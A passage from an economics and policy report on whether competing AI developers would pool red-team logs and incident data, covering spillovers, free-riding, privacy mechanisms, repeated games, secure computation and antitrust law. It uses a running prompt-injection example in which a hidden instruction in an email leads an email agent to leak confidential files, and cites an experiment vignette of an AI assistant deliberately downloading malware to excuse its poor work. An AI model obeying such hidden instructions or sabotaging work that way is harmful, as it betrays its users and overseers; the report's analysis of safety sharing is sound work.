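$$0.40 - 0.2K > 0.45 - 0.5K, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad K > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

A market leader gains by giving away all its records if a rival's accident would cost the leader more than a sixth of the market's value, even though sharing loses it customers. In a market worth $60 billion, sharing costs the leader $3 billion in profit, and an accident would have to cost it more than $10 billion for sharing to be worthwhile.

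That threshold applies if the only alternative is no sharing. Under the equal-gain contract, the leader earns 0.48 and the laggard's chance of an accident is still 46.7%. The leader would prefer full sharing to that contract only if K were above 0.3, or $18 billion. A spillover large enough to bring the leader into a pool may therefore not be enough to persuade the leader to share fully.

The accident rates in the example are also much too high for a real disaster. If full sharing cut the laggard's chance from 5% to 2%, an accident would have to cost the leader $100 billion to offset the same $3 billion in lost profit. The spillover equals the fall in the rival's chance of an accident multiplied by the loss an accident would cause the developer. If accidents are rare, a pool therefore justifies a given competitive loss only if the accidents it prevents would be very expensive.

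*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents the closest published model of this calculation. A laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to issue a public warning. Defenders respond to a warning by fixing vulnerable systems, which makes an industry-wide accident less likely. But a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely. The warning contains no technical instructions, whereas a shared log would usually give a rival more useful information, so pooling could put the laboratory at a greater competitive disadvantage.

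Laboratories that are further ahead have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they report hazards less often. Ding illustrates this with invented numbers. If a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of loss to itself, the formulas imply that 3.4% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a hazard would report it, compared with 5.3% of the others. These warnings make an accident less likely overall. But the laboratory bears the cost of reporting and may provoke a rival, so it would report only if the defensive benefit were larger than the added danger.

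An outside reward for reporting breaks that link. With a moderate reward, 18% of advanced laboratories and 28% of the others report, but the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, compared with 11% without the reward. A larger reward produces more warnings and makes an accident more likely than if nobody could issue any. This is an argument against paying developers for every report to a safety pool without considering how their rivals will react.

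Ding finds that a confidential channel to defenders works much better. When laboratories can choose between that channel and a public warning, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and about 31% of advanced laboratories report through one or the other. The channel works because the rival does not see the reports sent through it. A pool of rivals can offer that protection only if an independent organiser receives the reports and decides what the members may see.

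### Whether one developer's accident hurts the rest

The size of the spillover depends partly on whether customers blame the developer responsible or lose confidence in AI generally. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested this in two online experiments with about 1,400 people in total. Participants read about an assistant at work, described as either an AI or a human. The assistant either followed normal procedure or disrupted its colleagues' work by deliberately downloading malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind.

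People who read about the misbehaving chatbot also rated chatbot assistants in general as more likely to act immorally and less likely to act well. In the first experiment, readers judged human assistants in much the same way. In the second, the assistant had a name, and every participant rated both AIs and humans in general. One AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs, but their opinion of humans did not fall after one person's misconduct.

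Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 earlier experiments by Chiara Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's error lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's error lowered their opinion of other humans.

These experiments support the idea that one developer's accident can harm the others, but they measure attitudes rather than sales. Participants read short invented stories about an assistant with no known maker. A business choosing between two familiar developers might well distinguish the one whose agent leaked files from the other. The experiments therefore do not show that the harm to other developers is anywhere near a sixth of the market's value.

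If customers do make that distinction, developers compete on safety. In Tsoy's model, several firms build products on one provider's AI model and pay for extra safety training. Each firm invests partly to take customers from the others, so competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With six firms, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm would aim for about 2.3 times as much safety data as the industry optimum. A firm that had paid for those data to gain an advantage would have little reason to give them to its rivals.

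The provider in Tsoy's model is closer to a frontier developer, and it may invest too little in safety because it cannot collect the full value of that work from the firms that use its model. But Tsoy considers only one provider and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the analysis is more relevant to ordinary product failures than to the accidents that would hurt every developer.

Competition can also make sharing more attractive. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2004) study two firms that can tell each other about security breaches. They find that firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, the opposite of what Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, shared information makes customers more confident in the rival's product, so the rival can raise its price. The first firm then faces less pressure to cut its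 own price, which matters most when customers can easily switch. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, shared data lower the rival's costs, so it sells more or charges less.

Which model fits a safety pool better depends on what the rival does with the information. All the developers could gain if the mailbox repair mainly leads nervous businesses to pay for email agents, but the contributor is likely to lose if it mainly saves the rival money on refunds and support. Gal-Or and Ghose's result also requires that a firm does not lose too many customers when its competitor invests more in security. Even under those conditions, neither firm shares everything, because details of its breaches might leak to customers.

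An accident can also both help and hurt a rival. Say the mailbox developer has 600,000 customers and a competitor has 400,000. The competitor's agent leaks files, and 100,000 of its customers leave, 70,000 of them for the mailbox developer. If general alarm about email agents also drives away 5% of the mailbox developer's existing customers, or 30,000, the developer still has a net gain of 40,000. Because it gains from the accident, its safety spillover is negative. It would have a commercial reason to help prevent the leak only if it lost more than about 12% of its existing customers.

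Ordinary leaks may well fall below that level. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid probably would not, since customers and governments would likely question every developer's models. The spillover should therefore be strongest for the most serious risks, which may help explain why the Frontier Model Forum limits its exchange to threats to national security and public safety. A developer's profits would still reflect only part of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many of the people AI might harm are third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to protect them. It also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing could lose market share to a less cautious competitor. If that competitor could also use the cautious company's test results, it would avoid paying for the tests and still reach the market first.

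## Free-riding, withholding and staying in over time

A developer that wants to use its rivals' tests without sharing its own can still join the pool and send nothing of value. Under differential privacy, it loses little by doing this, because leaving out any one developer's data barely changes the pool's output.

### Why a blank file does almost as well as the truth

A participant can gain or lose at most 2ε by lying, so any report serves it nearly as well as the truth. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) identified this weakness in earlier work that relied on differential privacy to encourage honesty.

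Suppose reading the output of a pool to which all six members contribute fully lets a developer make fixes worth $10 million a year to it. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee as Pai and Roth state it preserves at least e^−0.1, or 90.5%, of that expected value when one member's data change. A developer that sends a blank file but keeps its access therefore loses at most 9.5%, or $950,000. If preparing its logs would cost $1.5 million, the developer does better by sending nothing. The true loss is probably smaller, since the developer can already read its own logs.

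The other five can reason the same way. If each blank file costs every member the full 9.5%, six blank files reduce the $10 million to $5.5 million, which is what the engineers would achieve with no pool. Each developer would be $3 million better off if all six contributed, but each can gain another $0.55 million by being the only one that doesn't contribute.

A give-to-get rule, under which only contributors may use the pool, changes part of this calculation. Say a developer can also submit trivial logs, such as 300 attacks written by a script that any model would refuse, at a cost of $50,000. Its yearly payoff, in millions of dollars, is then:

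| What the developer sends | Every member can read the output | Only contributors can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.05 | 5.5 |
| Trivial logs | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Full and honest logs | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The rule gives the developer a good reason to send something, but it doesn't encourage honesty, because the developer still benefits more from sending trivial logs than real ones.

### A punishment that needs a crowd

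Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz make honesty strictly better by occasionally holding people to what they said. Imagine a city that asks residents where they live before it decides where to build schools. It usually chooses sites that suit the reported addresses, using a differentially private method. With a small probability q, it picks the sites at random and assigns each child to the school nearest the reported address. A family that lied may then face a longer journey. Honesty is strictly best if

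$$q \, p \, \gamma \ge 2\varepsilon,$$

where γ is the least that a lie can cost in the outcome where it does the most harm, and p is the chance that a random pick produces that outcome.

A safety pool might use the method to choose between two filters, one for instructions hidden in emails and one for instructions hidden in web pages. In a punishment round, it would pick a filter at random and let only the developers that had reported the matching flaw install it. Suppose a developer that concealed its email flaw loses 0.2 when the pool picks the email filter, which happens in half of punishment rounds. At ε = 0.01, q must be at least 0.2, so the pool would have to choose at random at least one time in five. At ε = 0.1, q would have to be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability.

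In the other rounds, a small ε makes the choice of filter almost random when there are few members. The organiser picks each filter with a probability proportional to e^(nεF/2), where n is the number of members and F, between 0 and 1, measures how well the filter suits them on average. With 10,000 members and ε = 0.01, a filter that scores 1 is e^50 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0. With six members and the same ε, it is only 1.03 times as likely.

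The proof by Nissim and colleagues requires about 500 members in this example, and more than 27 even if every lie always does the greatest possible harm. The punishment is also odd for a safety pool, because it would deny a filter to a developer whose users need it.

### Rewarding developers for sending more

In a pool that shares exact transcripts, a member can free-ride without any noise to protect it, because it receives everything the others send even if it sends nothing. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, analyze what happens when each participant decides how much data to produce.

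Suppose six developers each want a model that detects attacks. With m records, the model's accuracy is 0.95 − 2/√m. Each record costs 0.001 to produce, and a developer's payoff is accuracy minus cost. A developer working alone would produce 100 records. If the pool gives everyone all the data, the six together also produce only 100, because a further record would cost its producer more than it adds to that developer's accuracy. When the developers' costs differ, the one with the lowest cost produces all the data and the rest produce none.

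Karimireddy and colleagues prevent this by tying the accuracy of each member's model to what that member contributes. A member that sends 100 records or fewer gets a model no better than it could have trained alone. Each further record brings an improvement worth slightly more than the record costs, until the member has the best model the whole pool can support. The last row below shows a more generous rule, in which each further record brings an improvement worth twice its cost.

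| | Records per developer | Total in the pool | Accuracy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 100 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Everyone gets everything | 17 on average | 100 | 0.75 | 0.73 on average |
| Access tied to contribution | 248 | about 1,490 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| The same, with double the reward | 169 | about 1,010 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Tying access to contribution produces about 15 times as much data as an open pool. But members end up no better off than if they had worked alone, because the rule uses the whole benefit of cooperation to extract more data. The participation constraint is only just satisfied, and any competitive loss would violate it. Doubling the reward reduces the data collected by a third but leaves each member a gain of 0.07 to offset such losses. The more generous rule is therefore probably better for competing developers.

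Forcing developers to share data would not solve the problem either. Karimireddy and colleagues imagine a law that makes self-driving car companies share their data, and warn that the companies might respond by collecting less. If a law made AI developers hand over every red-team log, some might do less red-teaming.

These results hold only if every record is equally useful and equally costly, and the organiser knows the costs and can detect fake data. Without that detection, a developer could reach its 248 records by generating fake ones with a script.

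### Comparing each member's data with the rest

One way to catch fake data is to check whether they resemble what everyone else sent. In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn that rewards for quantity encourage people to pad their submissions, and propose a penalty based on this comparison. To check one member's data, the organiser picks a random record from the other members' data and ranks it against their remaining records on some feature, such as length. The organiser then predicts that rank from the first member's data alone. The penalty is the square of the error, so predicting the 20th percentile when the true rank is the 60th gives a penalty of 0.16.

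If all the data come from the same source and the other members are honest, a member cannot expect to lower its penalty by changing its data, and more genuine records reduce the penalty. In tests on images and text, Clinton and colleagues found that submissions padded with AI-generated data received larger penalties than honest ones.

Competitors may also want to spoil each other's results. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies companies that each want an accurate estimate of an average and want their rivals' estimates to be wrong. A company can add random noise to the figure it sends, then remove the effect of that noise from the pooled average it gets back. This makes its rivals' estimates worse without harming its own. As long as the others use the pooled average at all, the company gains by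 adding more noise, so the pool becomes useless.

Dorner and colleagues restore honesty with fines. Each company pays C times the squared distance between its figure and the average, and the others share the money. With N companies, honesty is an equilibrium if

$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1},$$

which is 1/24 for six. Honest companies expect to pay nothing on balance. A company gains by joining the other five if its own error matters to it more than 0.24 times as much as its rivals' average error. So this method, unlike the random punishments, can work in a group of six.

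They also designed a version without money, in which the organiser returns a noisier average to any member whose figure looks suspicious. While using a language model to help check the proofs by computer, they found a mistake in this design. A company that ignores the pool's averages loses nothing when they get noisier, so it can distort its own figure without limit. Cutting off access would also deter only members that want it.

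Both kinds of comparison treat unusual data as a sign of dishonesty, which is a serious drawback for a safety pool. In the mailbox case, 40 of the developer's 300 attempts succeeded, or 13%. If the other five developers each report a success rate of 2%, the honest developer pays the largest fine. It could match their rate by withholding 35 of its 40 successes, which are the records the others most need.

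The comparison also fails if every company sends trivial logs, because trivial logs then look normal. Dorner and colleagues think companies would find it hard to coordinate on such a dishonest outcome, but they cite an earlier experiment in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium existed.

### Data that a developer can hold back and still use

A developer that withholds a log from the pool can usually still learn from it. Colin-Mourre and colleagues allow for this when they test whether companies would under-report under their equal-gain contract, which keeps relative market shares fixed. In the earlier example, the leader has 300 records and the laggard has 100. Their profits depend on how many they declare:

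| | Leader's profit | Laggard's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both declare everything | 0.480 | 0.213 |
| Leader declares 200 of its 300 | 0.470 | 0.232 |
| Laggard declares 50 of its 100 | 0.471 | 0.200 |

A developer that declares less than it has loses whether it is the laggard or the leader. If the laggard does this, it receives less under the contract. If the leader does, the laggard's data appear to improve the leader's model more than they really do, so the contract gives the laggard extra records to match.

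The proof that under-reporting never raises a company's profit assumes diminishing returns to data, which the hotel-booking models did not quite show. Colin-Mourre and colleagues therefore searched for profitable lies. A single company could gain at most 0.038% of its profit, and when two companies under-reported at once, neither gained more than 1.42%. Both maxima came from a market of ten companies with very unequal amounts of data and the easiest prediction task.

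Gains that small would hardly tempt anyone, but the calculation treats all records as interchangeable. Suppose the leader's 300 records are the mailbox developer's 300 attempts, 40 of which succeeded. If the leader reports honestly, the laggard receives 14 records, which would include about two successful attacks if chosen at random. If the leader hides the 40 successes and declares 260 records, the laggard receives 18, all of them failures. Under the formulas, the leader's profit falls from 0.480 to 0.477, but the four extra records it gives away are of little use, and it keeps all the successful attacks, which are the records that matter.

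*Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more optimistic result. In its model, two competing companies that train a shared machine-learning model both contribute all their data, even though each could free-ride on the other. More data improve both products, and each company gains more from its own improvement than it loses from its rival's.

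The result depends on an assumption by Meng and colleagues that a company's data improve its own product only if it contributes them to the shared model. This assumption does not suit red-team logs, since the mailbox developer can repair its own agent whether or not it shares the attack. If a company could train on its data privately, contributing them would help only its rival, and by the same profit formula it would contribute nothing.

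In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, the company with more data may refuse to join if customers can easily switch, even when both companies would contribute all their data. Meng and colleagues add that a payment from the company with less data can persuade the other to join when competition is moderate, but not when it is intense.

In *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024) look for a way for two companies to share that never gives either a reason to leave. The companies' products differ only in quality. If the companies share everything, their models become identical, and they undercut each other's prices until both revenues fall to zero. If only the company with the worse model shares, the gap in quality widens, which weakens price competition and raises both revenues.

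Werner and colleagues' scheme proceeds in rounds. The leader improves its model with the laggard's help, and then the laggard improves, but only as far as it can without reducing the leader's revenue below that of the previous round. Suppose the leader's quality starts at 0.80, the laggard's at 0.40, and the best possible is 0.90. The bargain they aim for takes the leader to 0.90 and the laggard to about 0.42. Neither company wants to leave, but the laggard's customers get almost nothing from the collaboration. The scheme also relies on both companies to exchange information honestly.

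### Cheating once or cooperating for years

Developers in a lasting pool meet again, and the threat of exclusion can keep them honest. Suppose that in each period a member gets a benefit of 3 from the others' data and pays a cost of 2 to contribute its own, so cooperation is worth 1 per period. If it cheats, it gets 3 for one period, after which the others exclude it and it gets 0. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Cooperation is the better choice if

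$$\frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{2}{3}.$$

The threshold is the cost divided by the benefit. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for collusion in academic peer review, where strangers agree to inflate each other's reviews. In both settings, the discount factor includes the chance that the relationship survives to the next round. The threshold for reviewers falls when a language model can write the inflated review, because colluding then takes less effort. Similarly, if automatic redaction cut a developer's cost from 2 to 1, its threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.33.

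Slow detection raises the threshold. If the others take k periods to notice, the cheat collects 3 in each of those periods, and cooperation requires δ^k to be at least 2/3. If they instead notice with a fixed probability ψ in each period, δ must be at least 2/(2 + ψ).

| When the others notice | Smallest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| After one period | 0.67 |
| After four periods | 0.90 |
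| After twelve periods | 0.97 |
| With a 25% chance each period | 0.89 |
| With a 5% chance each period | 0.976 |

If each period is a quarter of a year, a company that discounts the future at 10% a year and is sure that the pool will continue has a δ of about 0.976. If detection takes four quarters, cooperation would continue as long as the chance of the pool ending is no more than about 27% a year. If the chance of detection is 5% each quarter, almost any risk of the pool ending would end cooperation.

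Outsiders would easily notice a developer that sent nothing. But they might learn about the mailbox developer's 40 missing logs only if a tester or a rival found the same attack and someone could prove that the developer already knew about it. For this kind of withholding, the bottom row of the table seems more realistic than the top one.

Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, show that repeated interaction can reduce free-riding when it can be detected. They model organisations that keep retraining a shared model, with a punishment for any that stop contributing. In simulations, this reduced the number of free riders by up to 99.3% and increased the data used for training by up to 82.3%. But they assume that the central server can verify each organisation's contributions and that everybody's data come from the same distribution,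 and they leave out competition between the organisations.

False accusations also weaken the threat of exclusion. If an honest member has a 5% chance of wrongful exclusion each quarter and a cheat has a 25% chance of exclusion, the required δ rises from 0.89 to 0.95. Once the honest member's risk reaches a third of the cheat's, no δ is high enough. A pool that identifies cheats by their unusual data could easily exclude honest members by mistake.

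Exclusion must also leave the excluded developer worse off. If it could still get a benefit of 0.5 per period from published findings, the threshold with immediate detection would rise from 0.67 to 0.80. If it could get 1, it would have no reason to cooperate. A pool that publishes its lessons for everyone's safety therefore makes exclusion a weaker deterrent.

Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for AI developers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies a repeated game with imperfect alarms to AI governance, does not measure the discount factor or the detection probabilities. It also points out that punishments harsher than a return to non-cooperation might sustain cooperation where that simple threat fails. A pool might fine a member that withheld data, or announce publicly that it had done so, if members would agree to join on those terms.

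### When one developer expects to pull ahead

Developers racing for the lead are more tempted to cheat. Suppose withholding a finding brings a one-off gain of 7, perhaps because the developer can release a safer agent months before its rivals. Cheating is then worth 10 in the first period instead of 3, and cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.90 even if the others notice immediately.

The race may also shorten the time a developer expects to need the pool. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that it will pull so far ahead that the others' logs no longer help, a δ of 0.976 falls to about 0.88. That is enough to sustain honest contribution if the others detect cheating at once, but not if they take a year. A developer that knows exactly when it will leave has no reason to contribute honestly in its last period. If the others also know the date, they have no reason to contribute for its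 sake in that period, and the same reasoning can undo cooperation in every earlier period.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a related problem in which two companies decide when to stop developing a technology that could destroy them both. Racing forever can become self-enforcing if each company takes a long time to notice that the other has stopped, because the first to stop loses ground in the meantime. It can also become self-enforcing if each strongly suspects that its rival will never stop. A developer that sends its best logs first faces a similar risk, although it stands to lose much less.

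In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster detection can discourage companies from stopping early. A company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, improving detection can first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only when detection becomes fast enough. Members of a data pool who could see each other's contributions arrive might likewise all wait for someone else to go first. An organiser could avoid this by collecting everyone's logs before releasing any.

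A leader's departure would also reduce the benefit to the remaining members. If its logs provided a fifth of the benefit, the others would get 2.4 per period instead of 3, and the discount factor they need would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, or from 0.90 to 0.96 with detection after four periods. If its logs provided more than a third, the benefit would fall below the cost of 2, and the others would do better to leave too.

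## Lowering the cost of joining by other means: secure computation, use limits and law

Members have less reason to cheat or leave when contributing is less of a burden. Differential privacy eases one part of that burden, but in a pool of six the noise it adds also hides what members could learn from the data. Cryptography, contracts and legislation can ease the burden and leave the data accurate. They mostly reduce the loss of privacy and the legal and handling costs, and do less about the competitive loss when a rival uses the shared data to repair its product.

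### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to anyone. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, had 12, 5 and 20 serious incidents last year and want to know the total. Each splits its count into three pieces between 0 and 99. It picks two pieces at random and chooses the third so that the sum of all three ends in the right two digits. A's pieces are 61, 83 and 68, which add up to 212. A keeps the first, sends the second to B and sends the third to C. The others do the same with theirs:

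| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 61 | 83 | 68 | 12 |
| B's count | 27 | 90 | 88 | 05 |
| C's count | 74 | 35 | 11 | 20 |
| Last two digits of the column total | 62 | 08 | 67 | 37 |

Each developer adds up the pieces it holds and announces the last two digits of the sum. The three announcements, 62, 8 and 67, add up to 137, and the last two digits, 37, are the total. The pieces would have to be larger if the total could reach 100. B learns nothing about A's count from the 83 it received from A, because A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99 whatever its count.

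The method hides the inputs, but the total still reveals something about them. A can subtract its own 12 and learn that B and C had 25 incidents between them. If A and C share their counts with each other, they can work out B's exactly. The developers could have the computation add noise before it releases the total, so that nobody sees the true figure, but they would need as much noise as any other pool of their size.

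Secure computation also does not check that the inputs are true, so it makes joining safer without making honesty easier to enforce. B could enter 0 instead of 5, and nobody would see a document that contradicts it.

More elaborate versions can compare text. The mailbox developer and a rival could each enter a list of hidden instructions and learn only which ones appear on both lists. But a rival that needs the text has never seen the mailbox attack, so it would get no match. The members could instead train a shared filter on everyone's logs and give each member a copy. The privacy cost would fall because nobody would read anyone else's logs. The competitive loss would remain, because the filter would repair the rival's agent. Training on data that nobody may see also takes far more computing than ordinary training, which adds to the handling costs.

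### Intermediaries, redaction and delayed release

Developers can get the same sum with much less effort by sending their counts to a trusted intermediary, which announces the total. The intermediary can also test whether a submitted attack works, merge duplicates, or ask a contributor what a strange entry means. The Frontier Model Forum does a version of this job for its members, and has built what it calls "legal and technical architecture" to protect their intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

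An intermediary can withhold raw logs and the contributor's name from rivals, but it still sees everything. A thief who broke into its systems could find working attacks on six companies' products. Removing the contributor's name may also do little to hide its identity. If only three members sell email agents and one of them contributes the mailbox attack, each of the other two can narrow the source down to two companies.

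Redaction removes details before anyone else sees the log. In the mailbox case, the developer could replace each customer's name, address and file titles with placeholders, keeping the same placeholder for each detail throughout so that an engineer can still follow what the agent did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* covers personal data in its information-sharing activities, so the Forum evidently expects to receive some. Redaction lowers the part of the privacy cost that comes from harm to users. But if a person needs ten minutes to check each transcript, checking 10,000 would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work.

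The developer could also remove the hidden instruction and the agent's permissions. That would reduce its competitive loss, but what remained would be little more useful than a category label.

With staged access, members get more detail as time passes or as they show that they need it. Suppose a rival's repair would cost the mailbox developer $300,000 a month in lost sales for a year, after which everyone would have found the flaw anyway. If the pool holds the log back for six months, the loss falls from $3.6 million to $1.8 million. The delay also gives the developer time to repair its own agent first, so disclosure does less damage. But the rival's customers stay exposed during the delay. If attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding the flaw and using it on them, the chance over six months is about 11%.

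An organiser could avoid the delay by running the attack on every member's agent and giving the text only to members whose agents fail. Fewer people would then read the text, so it would be less likely to leak to attackers. But those members are the ones whose products would improve, so the competitive loss would hardly change.

### Limits on how recipients use the material

The Frontier Model Forum also limits members to nine kinds of use for shared material. Members may improve their threat detection, incident response plans, model evaluations, safeguards and monitoring systems. They may look for vulnerabilities in their own systems, do safety research and write internal safety policies. They may also use the material in safety-specific model development, which includes generating synthetic data to fine-tune a model against a known safety gap.

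A use limit reduces only the competitive loss from uses outside the permitted list. It would bar a rival from planning its next product around a report on another company's unreleased model, or from training on the logs to make a general-purpose model more capable. It would also lower the privacy cost if it stopped a rival's sales team from telling customers that the mailbox attack had worked in 40 of 300 attempts. But the list allows the rival to repair its own email agent, which is the purpose of the exchange, and that repair accounts for most of the competitive loss in the mailbox case.

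A breach would be hard to detect. A contributor could make a different harmless change to each recipient's copy, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the member that leaked it. It could also plant an unusual phrase in the logs and later check whether a rival's model can complete it. A match would suggest that the rival had trained on the logs, but it would not prove misuse, because some training is allowed. Proving misuse would require inspecting the rival's internal records or hearing from an employee. Misuse of a report on a dangerous capability is even harder to police, because an engineer who has read that something is possible can't forget it when choosing what to work on next.

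If misuse is worth $5 million to a member and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter it. The Forum's May 2026 brief names neither an auditor nor a penalty. Contributors must therefore rely largely on their rivals' good faith and wish to keep receiving material.

### Antitrust risk

Competitors that exchange information also run a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

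Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that sharing incident reports and testing each other's models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such work. The antitrust risk comes from commercial details shared along with the safety data, such as release dates and pricing plans. For example, a developer that shares a red-team log from an unreleased model discloses at least that the model exists.

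Even a small antitrust risk can be expensive, because the federal government, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and a plaintiff that wins damages normally gets three times its loss. A 1% chance of liability for a $100 million loss means $3 million in expected damages, before lawyers' fees. That amount could exceed the value of a modest pool to a member. In the joining inequality, expected damages belong with the legal and handling costs.

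Developers seem to worry about antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports testimony from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article supports a bill that its writers' organisation helped to shape, so they have a reason to stress the problem. The same six companies have nonetheless exchanged jailbreaks under the Forum's antitrust rules. The law has evidently made sharing slower and narrower without preventing it.

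The companies have had little official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under the old guidelines, the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful if its members held no more than 20% of the market or at least three independent research efforts competed with it. Felstead doubts that either test would have helped the leading AI developers. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. By August they had issued nothing on AI security, according to Just Security. In September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief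 Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

Two procedures might suit a pool better than they suit most AI safety work. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department is likely to respond to a plan. They can also notify the government of a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must then apply the rule of reason to the venture, and the notification can limit damages to the actual loss, which in the example above cuts the expected cost from $3 million to $1 million. Just Security objects that a review can take months and that urgent collaboration often has no formal contract. These are serious drawbacks for an engineer who has just found a flaw, but a pool that expects to run for years can wait for a review, and its members would sign a contract anyway.

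Sharing data through an intermediary does not remove the antitrust risk. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses American turkey producers of exchanging confidential price data through a benchmarking service, Agri Stats, and using it to cut supply and raise prices. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case in March 2026 but took no position on who should win. Sharing jailbreaks is much further from price-fixing than sharing price data is, but an organiser should still check what each submission contains.

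EU law similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors have a chapter on exchanging information, but they were not written with AI safety in mind. A regulation from the same year exempts some joint research. Felstead quotes its reasoning that research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, which the six leading developers almost certainly exceed. They would have to make their own case that a pool's benefits outweigh any harm to competition.

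### A cybersecurity law and an AI bill

American companies had similar doubts about sharing warnings of cyberattacks. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said they did not see antitrust law as an obstacle to legitimate sharing, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which says that private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also gives them some protection from liability.

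The Act remains in force through short-term extensions. Congress had extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026), and a further stopgap lasts until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long renewal has stalled because Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Developers planning a pool for the next decade cannot rely on a law that might lapse within days.

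Just Security also considers the Act too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover the present risks from AI. That is probably true of a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, since nobody has attacked a computer system. It is less clearly true of the mailbox attack, in which a stranger sends a malicious email and receives confidential files. That looks much like an ordinary cyberattack, except that the software the email fools is an AI agent.

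The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, the bill from Senators Banks and Schiff, would fill the gap for the most serious risks. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) protects exchanges about six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, if it threatens national security;
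- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or serves one of the four countries.

A jailbreak for weapons advice would clearly qualify, but an attack that leaks an ordinary company's files probably would not, unless one of the four countries was behind it. The mailbox developer may therefore have a better argument under the old cybersecurity law than under the new AI bill.

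The bill would also give use limits legal force. A recipient would lose the exemption if it used the material for anything other than AI security, or if it lacked reasonable internal controls against other uses. A company that claimed the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any part of the exchange with another purpose was insubstantial. That burden would encourage members to record who read each log and why, which would make misuse easier to detect. But losing the exemption is a penalty only if the exchange would otherwise break antitrust law and somebody sues. A rival that secretly used the mailbox logs to plan a new product might therefore face no penalty.

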